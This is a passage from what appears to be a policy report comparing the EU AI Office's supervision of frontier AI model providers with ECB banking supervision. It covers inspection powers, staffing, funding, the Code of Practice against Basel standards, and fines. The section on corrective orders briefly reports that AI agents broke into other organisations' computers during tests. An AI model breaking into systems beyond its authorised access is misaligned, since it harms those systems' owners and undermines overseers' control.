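The AI Office could therefore search OpenAI's office in Dublin if it suspected that ChatGPT broke a rule on AI systems, but not if it suspected that OpenAI had carelessly done the safety tests that Article 55 requires for the underlying model. This is odd, because Article 55 deals with much graver dangers. The amendment restricts the use of information from inspections to the purposes of the AI Act, which include Article 55, so evidence found in Dublin could perhaps support a case about the model. But a company would certainly go to court if it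 thought the AI Office was using an inspection of an AI system as a pretext for investigating the model.

The new inspection power will also be of limited use until December 2027, when the duties for high-risk systems start to apply. Before then, inspections of a chatbot would mostly concern prohibited uses and transparency. Inspectors cannot enter offices outside the EU, where the leading American companies do most of their research.

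| Source of knowledge | ECB and a bank | AI Office and a model's provider |
|---|---|---|
| Regular data | Returns in a common format | None, although signatories file reports on each model |
| Tests of the firm's models | Investigations, and permission for material changes | Evaluations, with access to the weights if necessary |
| Visits | Can enter business premises | No right of entry for duties on models |
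| Senior managers | Assesses new board members | No role |

Remote access to a model's weights is more useful than a visit to the company's offices for judging what the model can do. It is less useful for finding out whether managers ignored a warning from their own safety staff, or whether a contractor could leave with a copy of the weights. The AI Office has to rely mainly on what the company tells it in writing about such questions, and METR's review of Anthropic showed how much a review depends on who chooses the evidence.

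### How a supervisory college works

A supervisory college brings together the authorities that supervise different parts of one international bank. Suppose an Austrian bank owns a Czech subsidiary. The ECB is the home supervisor, responsible for the whole group. The Czech National Bank is a host supervisor, responsible for the subsidiary, because Czechia does not take part in the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM). The ECB organises the college, in which the authorities exchange information, agree a common work programme and coordinate their decisions.

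EU members of the college also try to agree each year on capital requirements for the group and its EU subsidiaries. They have four months from when the home supervisor submits its report on the group's risks. If the Czech authority wants a Pillar 2 requirement of 3% for the subsidiary and the ECB thinks 2% is enough, they disagree about €200 million of capital. Either can refer the dispute to the European Banking Authority (EBA) before the four months end. The EBA first tries to mediate and can then settle the dispute with a binding decision. If neither refers it, the ECB decides for the group and the Czech authority decides for the subsidiary.

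The ECB is sometimes the host supervisor, as it is for the Baltic subsidiaries of Swedish banks. According to the ECB, authorities from outside the EU can join a college if the EBA has found their confidentiality rules equivalent to the EU's. These authorities share information but have no vote on the EU members' joint decisions. G-SIBs also have separate crisis management groups, in which authorities prepare for a possible failure.

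Supervisory colleges cannot guarantee cooperation. The home supervisor may want capital to stay with the parent company, where it can support any part of the group, while the host supervisor wants it in the local subsidiary, where it protects local depositors. When the Belgian-Dutch bank Fortis was failing in 2008, the governments split it along national lines. EU law made colleges compulsory the following year and later added binding mediation, because discussion had not always settled such conflicts.

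### What takes the place of a college for AI

Within the EU, the Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models, so no supervisory college is needed. Supervision of these models is therefore more centralised than bank supervision, which still leaves smaller banks to national authorities. The AI Board, with representatives from every member state, advises the Commission and coordinates national authorities. It does not make joint decisions about models and has no process for binding mediation. The ECB is an observer in the board's group on AI in financial services, where bank and AI supervisors can exchange information.

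The ECB can discuss an American bank's Frankfurt subsidiary with the Federal Reserve, which examines the whole group as its home supervisor. The AI Office has no equivalent counterpart for American AI companies, because the United States has no federal body that continuously supervises frontier developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation began as a partner for voluntary testing. The AI Office is in effect both home and host supervisor for the French developer Mistral, but Mistral is an exception among the leading providers.

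The nearest international counterpart is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which the EU belongs along with Japan, South Korea, Britain, the United States and others. According to Christoph, its members are developing shared approaches to testing and documentation. If several institutes tested models in the same way, the AI Office could compare their results and would not have to invent every test itself. But the network was not set up to supervise individual companies, and it has no procedure for making joint decisions about a model or settling disputes.

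The lack of a home supervisor limits the AI Office's information more than its legal powers. A host bank supervisor normally has authority only over the local subsidiary or branch, whereas the AI Act applies directly to a foreign company that places a model on the EU market. The AI Office can therefore demand the weights of a model trained in Texas without asking any American authority. But if the company sends a misleading account of its internal tests, no American supervisor comparable to the Federal Reserve has seen the original results. The American government might also object to handing over the weights of its most advanced models, which it could regard as strategic assets.

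A real supervisory college would need an American authority with its own access to the companies, and confidentiality rules that both sides trusted. The British AI Security Institute already has much of the technical knowledge such a partner would need, but it is not a regulator or the American companies' home supervisor. Until an American supervisor exists, the AI Office can realistically share only test methods and, if the companies agree, some results.

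### A regulator that also promotes AI

The main advantage of placing the AI Office inside the Commission is that one authority can act for the whole EU. Christoph contrasts this with data protection law, where enforcement by 27 national authorities has often been slow and uneven. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against X within months of the rules taking effect for the largest platforms. This shows that the Commission can start cases quickly, although none of the early ones led to a fine in their first year.

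The disadvantage of placing the AI Office within the Commission is that the office must enforce the rules while also encouraging companies to adopt AI and making Europe more competitive. An official who found a serious flaw in a Mistral model would work for a department that also wants European AI companies to succeed. Combining these tasks could be useful, since officials who work closely with developers may understand the technology better. But bank supervisors have long worried about staff getting too close to the firms they oversee, which is why the ECB rotates the coordinators of its supervisory teams.

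The Commission has another conflict of interest because, unlike the ECB's Supervisory Board, it also negotiates trade agreements for the EU. It could be tempted to treat an American AI provider leniently in exchange for lower tariffs on European cars. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the EU's Digital Markets Act.

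The Google fine is evidence that the Commission can withstand such pressure, and EU treaties forbid commissioners, like ECB supervisors, to take instructions from governments. The ECB's independence can also be questioned, because the national supervisors on its board may want to protect their own countries' banks. But the board's job is to keep banks sound, whereas the Commission has to weigh AI safety against industrial growth and trade.

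Researchers and civil society groups have urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Dialogue is a sensible start while both sides are still learning, and banks' joint supervisory teams also settle many problems by talking. But when the dialogue is private, outsiders cannot tell whether it ended because the company fixed the problem or because the Commission wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington.

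The EU could reduce the conflict without creating a new agency. The ECB separates supervision from monetary policy within one institution, and the Commission could similarly separate the AI Office's safety and compliance units from those that promote AI. This would make it easier for officials to reach an honest finding about a model. Trade policy could still influence the response to that finding, because the Commission would still decide what to do.

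## Supervisory staff and budgets

The ECB spends almost €690 million a year on banking supervision and has well over 1,000 supervisory staff. The two AI Office units that enforce the rules for general-purpose models have 71 people between them. The gap per company is much smaller, because the ECB directly supervises more than 100 banks, while there are perhaps ten providers of systemic-risk models.

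### What the ECB spends on each bank

The ECB breaks down its 2025 spending on supervision as follows:

| Function | Cost |
|---|---|
| Direct supervision of significant banks | €346.3 million |
| Oversight of smaller banks, which national authorities supervise | €16.2 million |
| Specialist services and work that covers many banks at once | €327.3 million |
| Total | €689.8 million |

Direct supervision cost about €3.1 million for each of the 112 significant banks. Including the banks' share of the specialist and shared work raises the figure to €5.9 million.

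On-site inspections cost €104.5 million, a sum that overlaps with the figures in the table. If it covers the year's 163 inspections and 77 investigations of internal models, each cost about €435,000 on average. Inspection spending was €20.4 million higher than in 2024, but most of the increase arose because the ECB changed how it classifies its costs.

All these figures understate the resources needed to supervise a large bank. Most members of the joint supervisory teams work for national authorities, which pay their salaries and often charge banks separate fees.

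### How many people the AI Office has

Published counts of the AI Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they cover different units:

- **Autumn 2025:** more than 125 people in the whole office, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.
- **June 2026:** more than 140 in the whole office, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, takes these figures from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible.
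- **28 July 2026:** 36 in the unit that evaluates models, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.
- **End of July 2026:** 71 in the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.
- **September 2026:** about 40 in the safety unit, in a New York Times article summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

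Roughly 40 people work in the safety unit and 30 in compliance, so about half the office works on enforcement. The July figure of 36 may leave out some temporary staff, but the difference is too small to matter.

The plans for new posts are harder to reconcile. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the office wanted 53 more people, partly to run a sandbox in which companies can test AI systems under supervision. In July 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) put the expansion at 38 people. Politis reported about 40 new posts in the two enforcement units during 2027, probably the same posts as McNeil's 38. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people.

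Not all of them will work on Article 55. The compliance unit also deals with providers below the top tier, and the Digital Omnibus has given the office more AI systems to supervise. The 60 members of the scientific panel can help, but they are outside advisers. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission department that houses the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández.

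### Staff per company

The Code of Practice was drafted on the expectation that the top tier would have 5 to 15 providers, so the table assumes ten. It uses 30 providers for general-purpose models as a whole, because Forkast reports that the AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 in August 2026. The table's figure of 1,000 staff for the ECB is a minimum.

| Staff counted | Companies counted | Staff per company |
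|---|---|---|
| AI safety unit (40) | Providers of systemic-risk models (10) | 4 |
| Both enforcement units (71) | Providers of systemic-risk models (10) | 7 |
| Both enforcement units (71) | All providers of general-purpose models (30) | 2.4 |
| ECB supervisory staff (1,000) | Significant banks (112) | 9 |

Only about half of the ECB's supervisory spending goes on direct supervision of significant banks. At that share, its ratio would fall to four or five people per bank. However, the ratio leaves out national supervisors, and including them would raise it. On these figures, the AI Office could give each top-tier provider its own small team, though smaller than the team supervising a large bank.

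The comparison is less favourable on spending. If each person in the two enforcement units cost the Commission €150,000 a year, including office space and equipment, the total would be €10.7 million, or about €1.1 million for each of ten providers. That is roughly a third of what the ECB spends on direct supervision of a bank.

Staff per company is a fair guide to how well officials can get to know one firm but a poor guide to whether they can test its models, because much of the testing work takes the same effort for three companies as for 30. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months on a single cyber range. If the safety unit divided its 40 people equally among the four risks that signatories must always assess, ten would cover the risk from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons at every provider. They would need to design tests, read Model Reports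 and follow the research.

The ECB has the same kind of shared work, and spends almost as much on it as on direct supervision. It can spread the cost over 112 banks and compare their answers to the same question. Totals matter more for shared work, and the AI Office's are far smaller than the ECB's. The ECB spent €37.1 million on outside consultants alone in 2025. The AI Office's reported budget is €46.5 million, which appears to be its starting budget rather than a yearly one. Transformer attributes the figure to the Center for Future Generations, a think tank.

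### Whether more attention makes banks safer

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the riskiest banks. A simple comparison of banks that receive more and less supervision would therefore make supervision look harmful.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) addresses this problem by using banking groups' size rankings within Federal Reserve districts. Each of the 12 districts has a Reserve Bank that supervises the banking groups based there. The largest groups in a district get extra attention, even if they would not be among the largest elsewhere. A group with $20 billion in assets might rank third in a district of small banks but fifteenth in a district with several very large ones. It would get more attention in the first district for a reason that has little to do with how risky it is.

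Federal Reserve data on examiners' time show that the five largest banking groups in a district get 15 to 50% more supervisory hours than groups of similar size outside the top five, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog. Hirtle and colleagues then matched top-ranked groups with groups in other districts that were similar in size, local market share, complexity and type of business.

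Bad loans made up a 15 to 25% smaller share of lending at the groups that received more attention, and these groups' earnings fluctuated less. The difference in risk was greatest in downturns, when a failure does the most damage. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours are associated with a 9 to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings. That fall reduces the probability of default by about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would, which is similar to the surcharge many G-SIBs must meet. The closely supervised groups were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

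The main weakness is that the largest bank in a region may be safer for some other reason, such as weak local competition. The researchers tried several ways of allowing for this but could not rule it out, and they could not observe how good the supervision was. They also cite two studies that found banks took more risk after a nearby supervisory office closed.

Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors' attention gives a bank's own risk managers more influence, and that supervisors pass on good practice from one bank to another. Both could happen at AI companies. For example, a safety team that expects detailed questions from the AI Office has a better argument for delaying a release. But the study measured the effect of additional hours from experienced examiners who already had data, ratings and established methods. The first few officials assigned to an AI company might achieve more,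 because there is almost no supervision yet, or less, because they don't yet know what to look for.

American bank supervisors are cutting staff. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve said it would cut its central supervision division by about 30%, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026. That cut did not cover the regional Reserve Banks, where most examiners work. The FDIC also planned to cut about a fifth of its workforce in 2025. If Bowman is right that examiners spend too long on procedures, losing some of those hours may do little harm. The study cannot settle this because its count of hours does not distinguish time spent on committee minutes from time spent on bad loans.

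### How many more people the AI Office needs

Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts made the same request in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called in December 2024 for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone.

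If the 2027 posts are filled, the two units would need another 49 people to reach 160. That would be 16 for each of ten top-tier providers, which no longer looks small compared with the ECB. The 2030 date for reaching full strength is harder to defend than the number of staff. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, so the full team would arrive many generations of models too late.

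Recruitment has been slow even for the posts that exist. Transformer describes several causes:

- **Pay.** Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year.
- **Time.** Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.
- **Nationality.** Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities.
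- **Location.** Europe has few specialists in advanced AI, and many of them prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels.

In autumn 2025 the safety unit still had no head, and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as adviser. It has also hired some people with very suitable experience, including one from Google and one from the UK institute. At least two of its staff left for the UK institute in 2025.

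The UK institute started with £100 million and had about 250 people in August 2025, some 90 of them technical. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, attributes this flexibility to a decision to free it from much of the government's bureaucracy. The institute has no law to enforce, so all its technical staff can concentrate on research and testing. The AI Office has to assign some of its much smaller staff to legal work, but unlike the institute, it can compel a company to hand over a model.

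The ECB can recruit much more easily. It usually advertises jobs internally first, so it hired only 22 people from outside for longer-term supervisory posts in 2025. National authorities have also been training bank supervisors for decades. Frontier AI has no such pool of trained supervisors, and the people who know most about testing these models mostly work for the companies that make them.

### Who pays

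Banks pay for the ECB's supervision through yearly fees, which came to €690 million for 2025. The fees equalled 0.16% of all supervised banks' administrative expenses and depreciation. For significant banks, the share was 0.19%. At that average rate, a significant bank with €5 billion of such costs would pay €9.5 million, although its actual fee depends on its importance and risk profile.

A supervisor funded by fees might be tempted to please the firms that pay them. The ECB mostly avoids this problem because its Governing Council sets the budget and banks cannot withhold payment. It also has no financial incentive to fine banks, since penalties (€28.5 million in 2025) do not reduce the fees or fund supervision.

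The AI Office gets its money from the EU budget, where it competes with the Commission's other priorities. The AI Act does not let it charge providers, though the EU could change that. The Commission already charges the largest online platforms for supervision under the Digital Services Act, up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual profit. That formula would suit AI badly, because a developer that was losing money would pay nothing however dangerous its models were. The bank formula, which uses expenses, would avoid this.

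Suppose the providers of systemic-risk models together spend €100 billion a year on staff, computing, depreciation and other running costs for AI, and a fifth of that relates to the EU. These are round numbers chosen for illustration. A levy at the banks' rate of 0.16% would raise:

| Costs that count | Yearly levy | Supervisors it would pay for, at €150,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide costs, €100 billion | €160 million | About 1,070 |
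| EU share, €20 billion | €32 million | About 210 |
| EU share if total costs are half as high, €10 billion | €16 million | About 110 |

Pour Demain recommends 160 supervisors, who would cost €24 million a year. A levy on the €20 billion EU share would more than cover that amount, which is 0.024% of the providers' worldwide costs, so affordability is not a serious objection.

A levy would help less with the hiring problems, since EU pay scales and citizenship rules would still apply. But the AI Office could spend some of the money on outside evaluators and computing power to support its existing specialists, much as the ECB pays for consultants.

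## Codes of practice and Basel standards as routes to compliance

The Code of Practice is voluntary for AI companies, while the Basel standards are voluntary for countries. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still meet the obligations in Article 55 if it sells a systemic-risk model in the EU. Banks have no obligations under a Basel standard until their country enacts it, after which they cannot opt out.

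### What following the Code proves

According to the text of Article 55 in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a provider can show that it meets its duties by following a code of practice, complying with a European harmonised standard, or satisfying the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of compliance. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, describes the Code as a non-binding document that explains how providers can technically carry out their duties. A signatory that breaks one of the Code's commitments therefore does not automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest way to prove compliance.

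A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. It has a stronger legal effect than the Code because a provider that complies with it gets a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. If a standard prescribed a set of cyberattack tests and a provider ran them properly, the Commission would have to accept that the provider had met that part of its evaluation duty unless there was evidence to the contrary. If the provider ran the same tests under the Code, the results would be good evidence, but the Commission could still decide that this model needed further evaluation.

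Under Article 55, providers can rely on a code only until a harmonised standard appears. None exists yet for systemic-risk models, and the experience with high-risk AI systems suggests that providers may be relying on the Code for years. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, late standards helped make compliance with the rules for high-risk systems more burdensome than expected.

### How the Code got its legal effect

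Signing is useful only if the authorities accept the Code as adequate. Under the original Article 56, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the AI Office and the AI Board had to assess whether the Code covered the legal duties and publish their conclusion. They found the Code's text adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, but did not assess whether any company followed it.

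The original article also let the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Lawmakers never explained what that meant. On one reading, the Code would have become the only acceptable way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it. The Digital Omnibus removed this power in July 2026. The Commission now assesses a code's adequacy itself, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code, which presumably now means one that has passed this assessment.

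If a code had not been ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have made common rules for all providers. This gave companies a good reason to help draft the code, since the Commission's rules would have been mandatory and might have been stricter. The power is still in the Act, and the Commission could probably use it if it later found that the Code had become inadequate, though the article does not clearly cover that case.

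### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The idea of a code seems to have come from France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023, their governments opposed "un-tested norms" for the models on which AI systems are built and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Negotiators then added codes of practice to the Act in the final months of talks.

The AI Office opened the process in July 2024. It received 427 responses to a public consultation, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting that September. It appointed 13 independent experts, whom it did not pay, to lead the working groups and write the text. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and a majority worked at institutions outside the EU. Unlike European standards bodies, the experts did not need consensus, and they adopted some rules that many participants opposed.

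The drafters worked very quickly, expanding the code from 36 pages to 66 in the five weeks between the first draft and the second. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 11 March 2025, and participants had 19 days to comment on it. The final version came out on 10 July, more than two months after the legal deadline.

AI companies had better access to the drafters than anyone else. The drafters held special workshops for them, while most other participants had four large online meetings at which few people could speak. Any group could ask for a private meeting. The Act partly supports this difference, because it invites providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, whereas academics and civil society may "support the process". Companies also know most about how their models work. But a code that no major company signed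 would have been nearly useless, which gave the companies leverage over the text.

Outsiders cannot tell how much they used it. The experts may not reveal details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees.

In April 2025, Verfassungsblog (2025), a website on constitutional law, published an argument that the experts' third draft of the Code went beyond the duties in the Act and that the drafting process conflicted with EU procedural law. On this view, the Commission would exceed its powers if it approved the draft unchanged. The objection is weaker now that the Commission cannot give the Code general validity, but it still matters to companies that would rather not sign, because the Commission uses the Code as a benchmark for them too.

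### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The requirement on large-scale illegal discrimination changed twice during drafting. An example of such discrimination is a model in recruitment software used across the EU that rejects qualified women's job applications more often than men's.

| Version | What a signatory had to do about large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|
| First and second drafts, November and December 2024 | Treat it as a systemic risk and assess it |
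| Third draft, March 2025 | Nothing, unless it chose to consider the risk |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Consider risks to fundamental rights, then decide whether any of them is systemic |

Carey cites the third draft as an example of how the process favours risks that engineers can measure. Counting the hacking tasks a model completes is easier than measuring discrimination in thousands of products that use the model in different ways.

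The experts may also have had a legal reason. The AI Office noted in the second draft that the Act already defines systemic risk, and suggested that guidelines might be a better place for some of this material. Hacker and colleagues reluctantly conclude that a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models. If so, discrimination often doesn't qualify, because older models discriminate too. The final version restored only part of the requirement.

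### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This total is a poor measure of how many developers of systemic-risk models have signed, because companies without such a model can sign too, as did Pleias, a French developer of small language models.

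xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It complained that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Act expressly allows a partial signature only in the opposite case, when a provider without a systemic-risk model leaves out the safety duties. The Commission accepted xAI's choice anyway, so in practice the three chapters work as separate codes.

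Meta declined to sign any part of the Code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, and neither were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### What the Commission promises and demands

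The Commission has published guidelines on how it will treat companies that sign the Code and those that do not. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says they will guide its enforcement. For signatories, it will focus on whether they follow the Code. It has also promised not to treat them as having broken their commitments merely because they needed time to put every measure in place. Signing can also reduce a fine.

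A company that has not signed the Code must report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with the Code's. Suppose Meta released a systemic-risk model without using outside evaluators. In its gap analysis, it would have to acknowledge that the Code normally requires them and explain what it had done instead, such as having a separate internal team repeat every test. It could also expect more requests for information and access to the model, because the AI Office would know less about how it worked.

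Bertuzzi reported that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some basis, since answering extra questions takes money and staff time. But a supervisor needs more information from a company that uses its own method than from one that uses a method the supervisor already knows. The questioning would become unfair if the AI Office continued it after the company had given a good explanation.

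Signatories also have some leverage over later versions of the Code. The AI Office will review it at least every two years, and companies will have to decide whether to sign each update. They can withdraw at any time. If a new version were much stricter, several might leave together, and the AI Office's small staff would have to assess each company's methods separately. Signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code.

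### How a Basel standard reaches a bank

The Basel Committee is made up of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. They publish draft standards for comment and then decide by consensus. Banks can lobby them but have no seat on the committee. In December 2017, the heads of these authorities approved the last major part of Basel III, which limits how far banks can reduce their capital requirements by using internal models.

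The best-known limit is the output floor. Suppose a bank's own models give risk-weighted assets of €60 billion, while the standard method gives €100 billion. The floor requires the bank to use at least 72.5% of the standard figure, or €72.5 billion. If the bank needs capital worth 15% of its risk-weighted assets, its requirement rises from €9 billion to about €10.9 billion.

These Basel standards did not bind European banks until the EU passed its own laws. The Commission proposed them in October 2021, and the Parliament and the member states' governments adopted them in 2024. A regulation containing most of the capital rules has applied directly to banks since 1 January 2025. A directive covers matters such as supervisors' powers, and each member state had to turn it into national law by January 2026. Lawmakers also gave the EBA about 140 tasks, many of which involve drafting technical rules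 that become binding when the Commission adopts them.

The EU law differs from the Basel text in several places. The floor started at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026 and will not reach 72.5% until 2030, so it won't affect the bank in the example until 2028, when 65% of the standard figure will exceed the bank's own €60 billion. Most European companies have no credit rating, and the Basel standard generally counts a loan to an unrated company at its full value. Until the end of 2032, EU banks may count such a loan at 65% when they calculate the floor, if the yearly chance of default under their models is no more than 0.5%. A €10 million loan then counts as €6.5 million.

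### The trading-book delay and the American rules

The package also includes new rules for the trading book, the securities and derivatives that a bank holds to trade. EU lawmakers let the Commission postpone these rules by up to two years if other major jurisdictions fell behind or adopted weaker versions. In 2024 the Commission postponed them from January 2025 to January 2026, and in 2025 it postponed them again, to January 2027. It was mainly waiting for the United States, because European banks compete with American ones in these markets and did not want to face higher requirements first.

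In 2023, American regulators proposed their version of the Basel standards, which would have raised CET1 requirements by an estimated 16% for the banking groups it covered. The banks campaigned hard against it. A revised plan in 2024 would have raised the requirements by a projected 9% for G-SIBs, according to EconoTimes. The revised plan was clearly more lenient, but the exact difference can't be calculated from these figures because they cover different groups of banks.

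In March 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies withdrew the 2023 plan and issued three new proposals, as R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) describes. In early December, American banks were still not subject to the final part of the agreement reached in Basel nine years earlier. The Federal Reserve expected to finish the final rules shortly, along with its changes to the G-SIB surcharge, but gave no date.

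### Published grades for countries

The Basel Committee cannot force a member to enact a standard, so it relies on publicity. Officials from other jurisdictions compare a member's rules with the Basel text and grade them as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The committee then publishes their report. Some countries have corrected their rules during the assessment.

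In December 2014, the committee found the EU "materially non-compliant" overall, while the United States was "largely compliant". Eight of the 14 parts of the EU's rules received the top grade. One received the lowest, mainly because the EU exempted banks from a capital charge on many derivatives contracts with non-financial companies. The EU kept that exemption when it rewrote its rules ten years later, so the embarrassment of a bad grade is apparently not enough to make a government give up a policy that its companies value.

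The AI Act requires less public reporting. The Commission must monitor how well signatories achieve the Code's objectives, but it must publish only its assessment of whether the Code is adequate. Investors can read how European capital rules differ from the Basel text, but nobody outside the AI Office can compare OpenAI's practice with Google's in the same way. The Commission could probably publish grades for signatories without new legislation if it left out trade secrets and security details.

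### When a large player stays out

The EU postponed its own trading-book rules in response to the American delay, which directly changed what European banks had to do. Meta's refusal to sign the Code has had no comparable effect. Google and OpenAI still signed, and they would gain little by leaving, since a provider that leaves keeps all its duties and can expect more questions.

The Commission's first decisions about companies that have not signed the Code will also affect those that have. If it accepted an explanation of compliance from Meta that was much weaker than what the Code requires, signatories could withdraw and offer the same explanation, and the weaker method would become the real standard. Bank supervisors within one country do not have this problem, because a bank cannot propose its own alternative to the output floor.

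### Who should write the detail

Carey accepts that delegation is common in risk regulation but finds it unusual to let companies help define dangers this severe and wide-ranging. An industry can also use a code to promote its own idea of responsible behaviour, as another scholar has argued about online gambling.

The objection is partly overstated, because independent experts wrote the Code and overruled companies on some points. It is stronger on questions the experts left open, such as each company's limits for acceptable risk.

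Defenders of the Code answer that methods change too fast to be written into a statute. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and ChatGPT appeared halfway through. If lawmakers had written the best cyberattack test of 2024 into Article 55, providers would now have to run a test that every leading model passes. The Code took about a year from the first call for participants to adoption, whereas the final Basel III package took seven years from international agreement to EU law.

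This is a good argument for keeping the detail out of the statute, but it leaves open who should write that detail. Public officials write the Basel standards, which are also outside the statute until a country enacts them. The process is slow mainly because 28 jurisdictions have to agree and then legislate separately. The EU could have its own officials write rules for AI models much faster, if it had officials who knew enough.

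The AI Office was only a few months old when drafting of the code of practice began in 2024, so it was sensible to use outside experts. By the review due in 2027, the Office should have two years of Model Reports and perhaps some evaluations of its own. It could then at least propose common limits for the four risks that every signatory must assess, and ask companies to justify any departure from them.

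## Corrective orders, fines and the first AI Act investigations

The European Commission can make the provider of a dangerous model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. By early December 2026 the Commission had done neither. Its first formal cases will probably concern AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers during tests, though lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers those tests. The ECB fines banks fairly little, but it can limit their dividends, remove their managers and take away their licences.

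### What the Commission can order

According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request three kinds of measure where they are "necessary and appropriate":

| Measure | Further condition |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and foreign providers' EU representatives | None |
| Safeguards against a systemic risk | An official evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a risk at EU level |
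| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | None |

The article calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

The first row does not mention Article 55. If a provider did its adversarial testing carelessly, the Commission could fine it or even take the model off the market, but Article 93 doesn't expressly let the Commission order the provider to repeat the tests. To order safeguards, the Commission would first have to evaluate the model. The omission may be a drafting error. A recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page states more broadly that compliance should be enforceable through requests for appropriate measures. A court might also accept that the power to withdraw a model includes the power to demand milder measures.

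Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers safeguards during these talks, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a company whose model is very good at hacking might offer to give only vetted security firms access to that ability. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. A settlement can reduce the danger quickly, but it leaves open whether the company broke the law, so other providers learn less from it.

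In urgent cases, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens a formal case, including keeping a model off the market. It needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, based on a first look at the evidence, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is the closest the AI regime comes to letting a supervisor stop a release. However, the power comes from the Commission's own implementing regulation, and neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions it. A provider whose launch was blocked could argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power that lawmakers never granted.

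The recital also gives providers procedural rights from the EU's general law on product checks. The authority must state its reasons and explain how to appeal, and must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before acting.

### From a suspected breach to a fine

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers for intentional or negligent breaches. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to providers with turnover below €500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, while a start-up with €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

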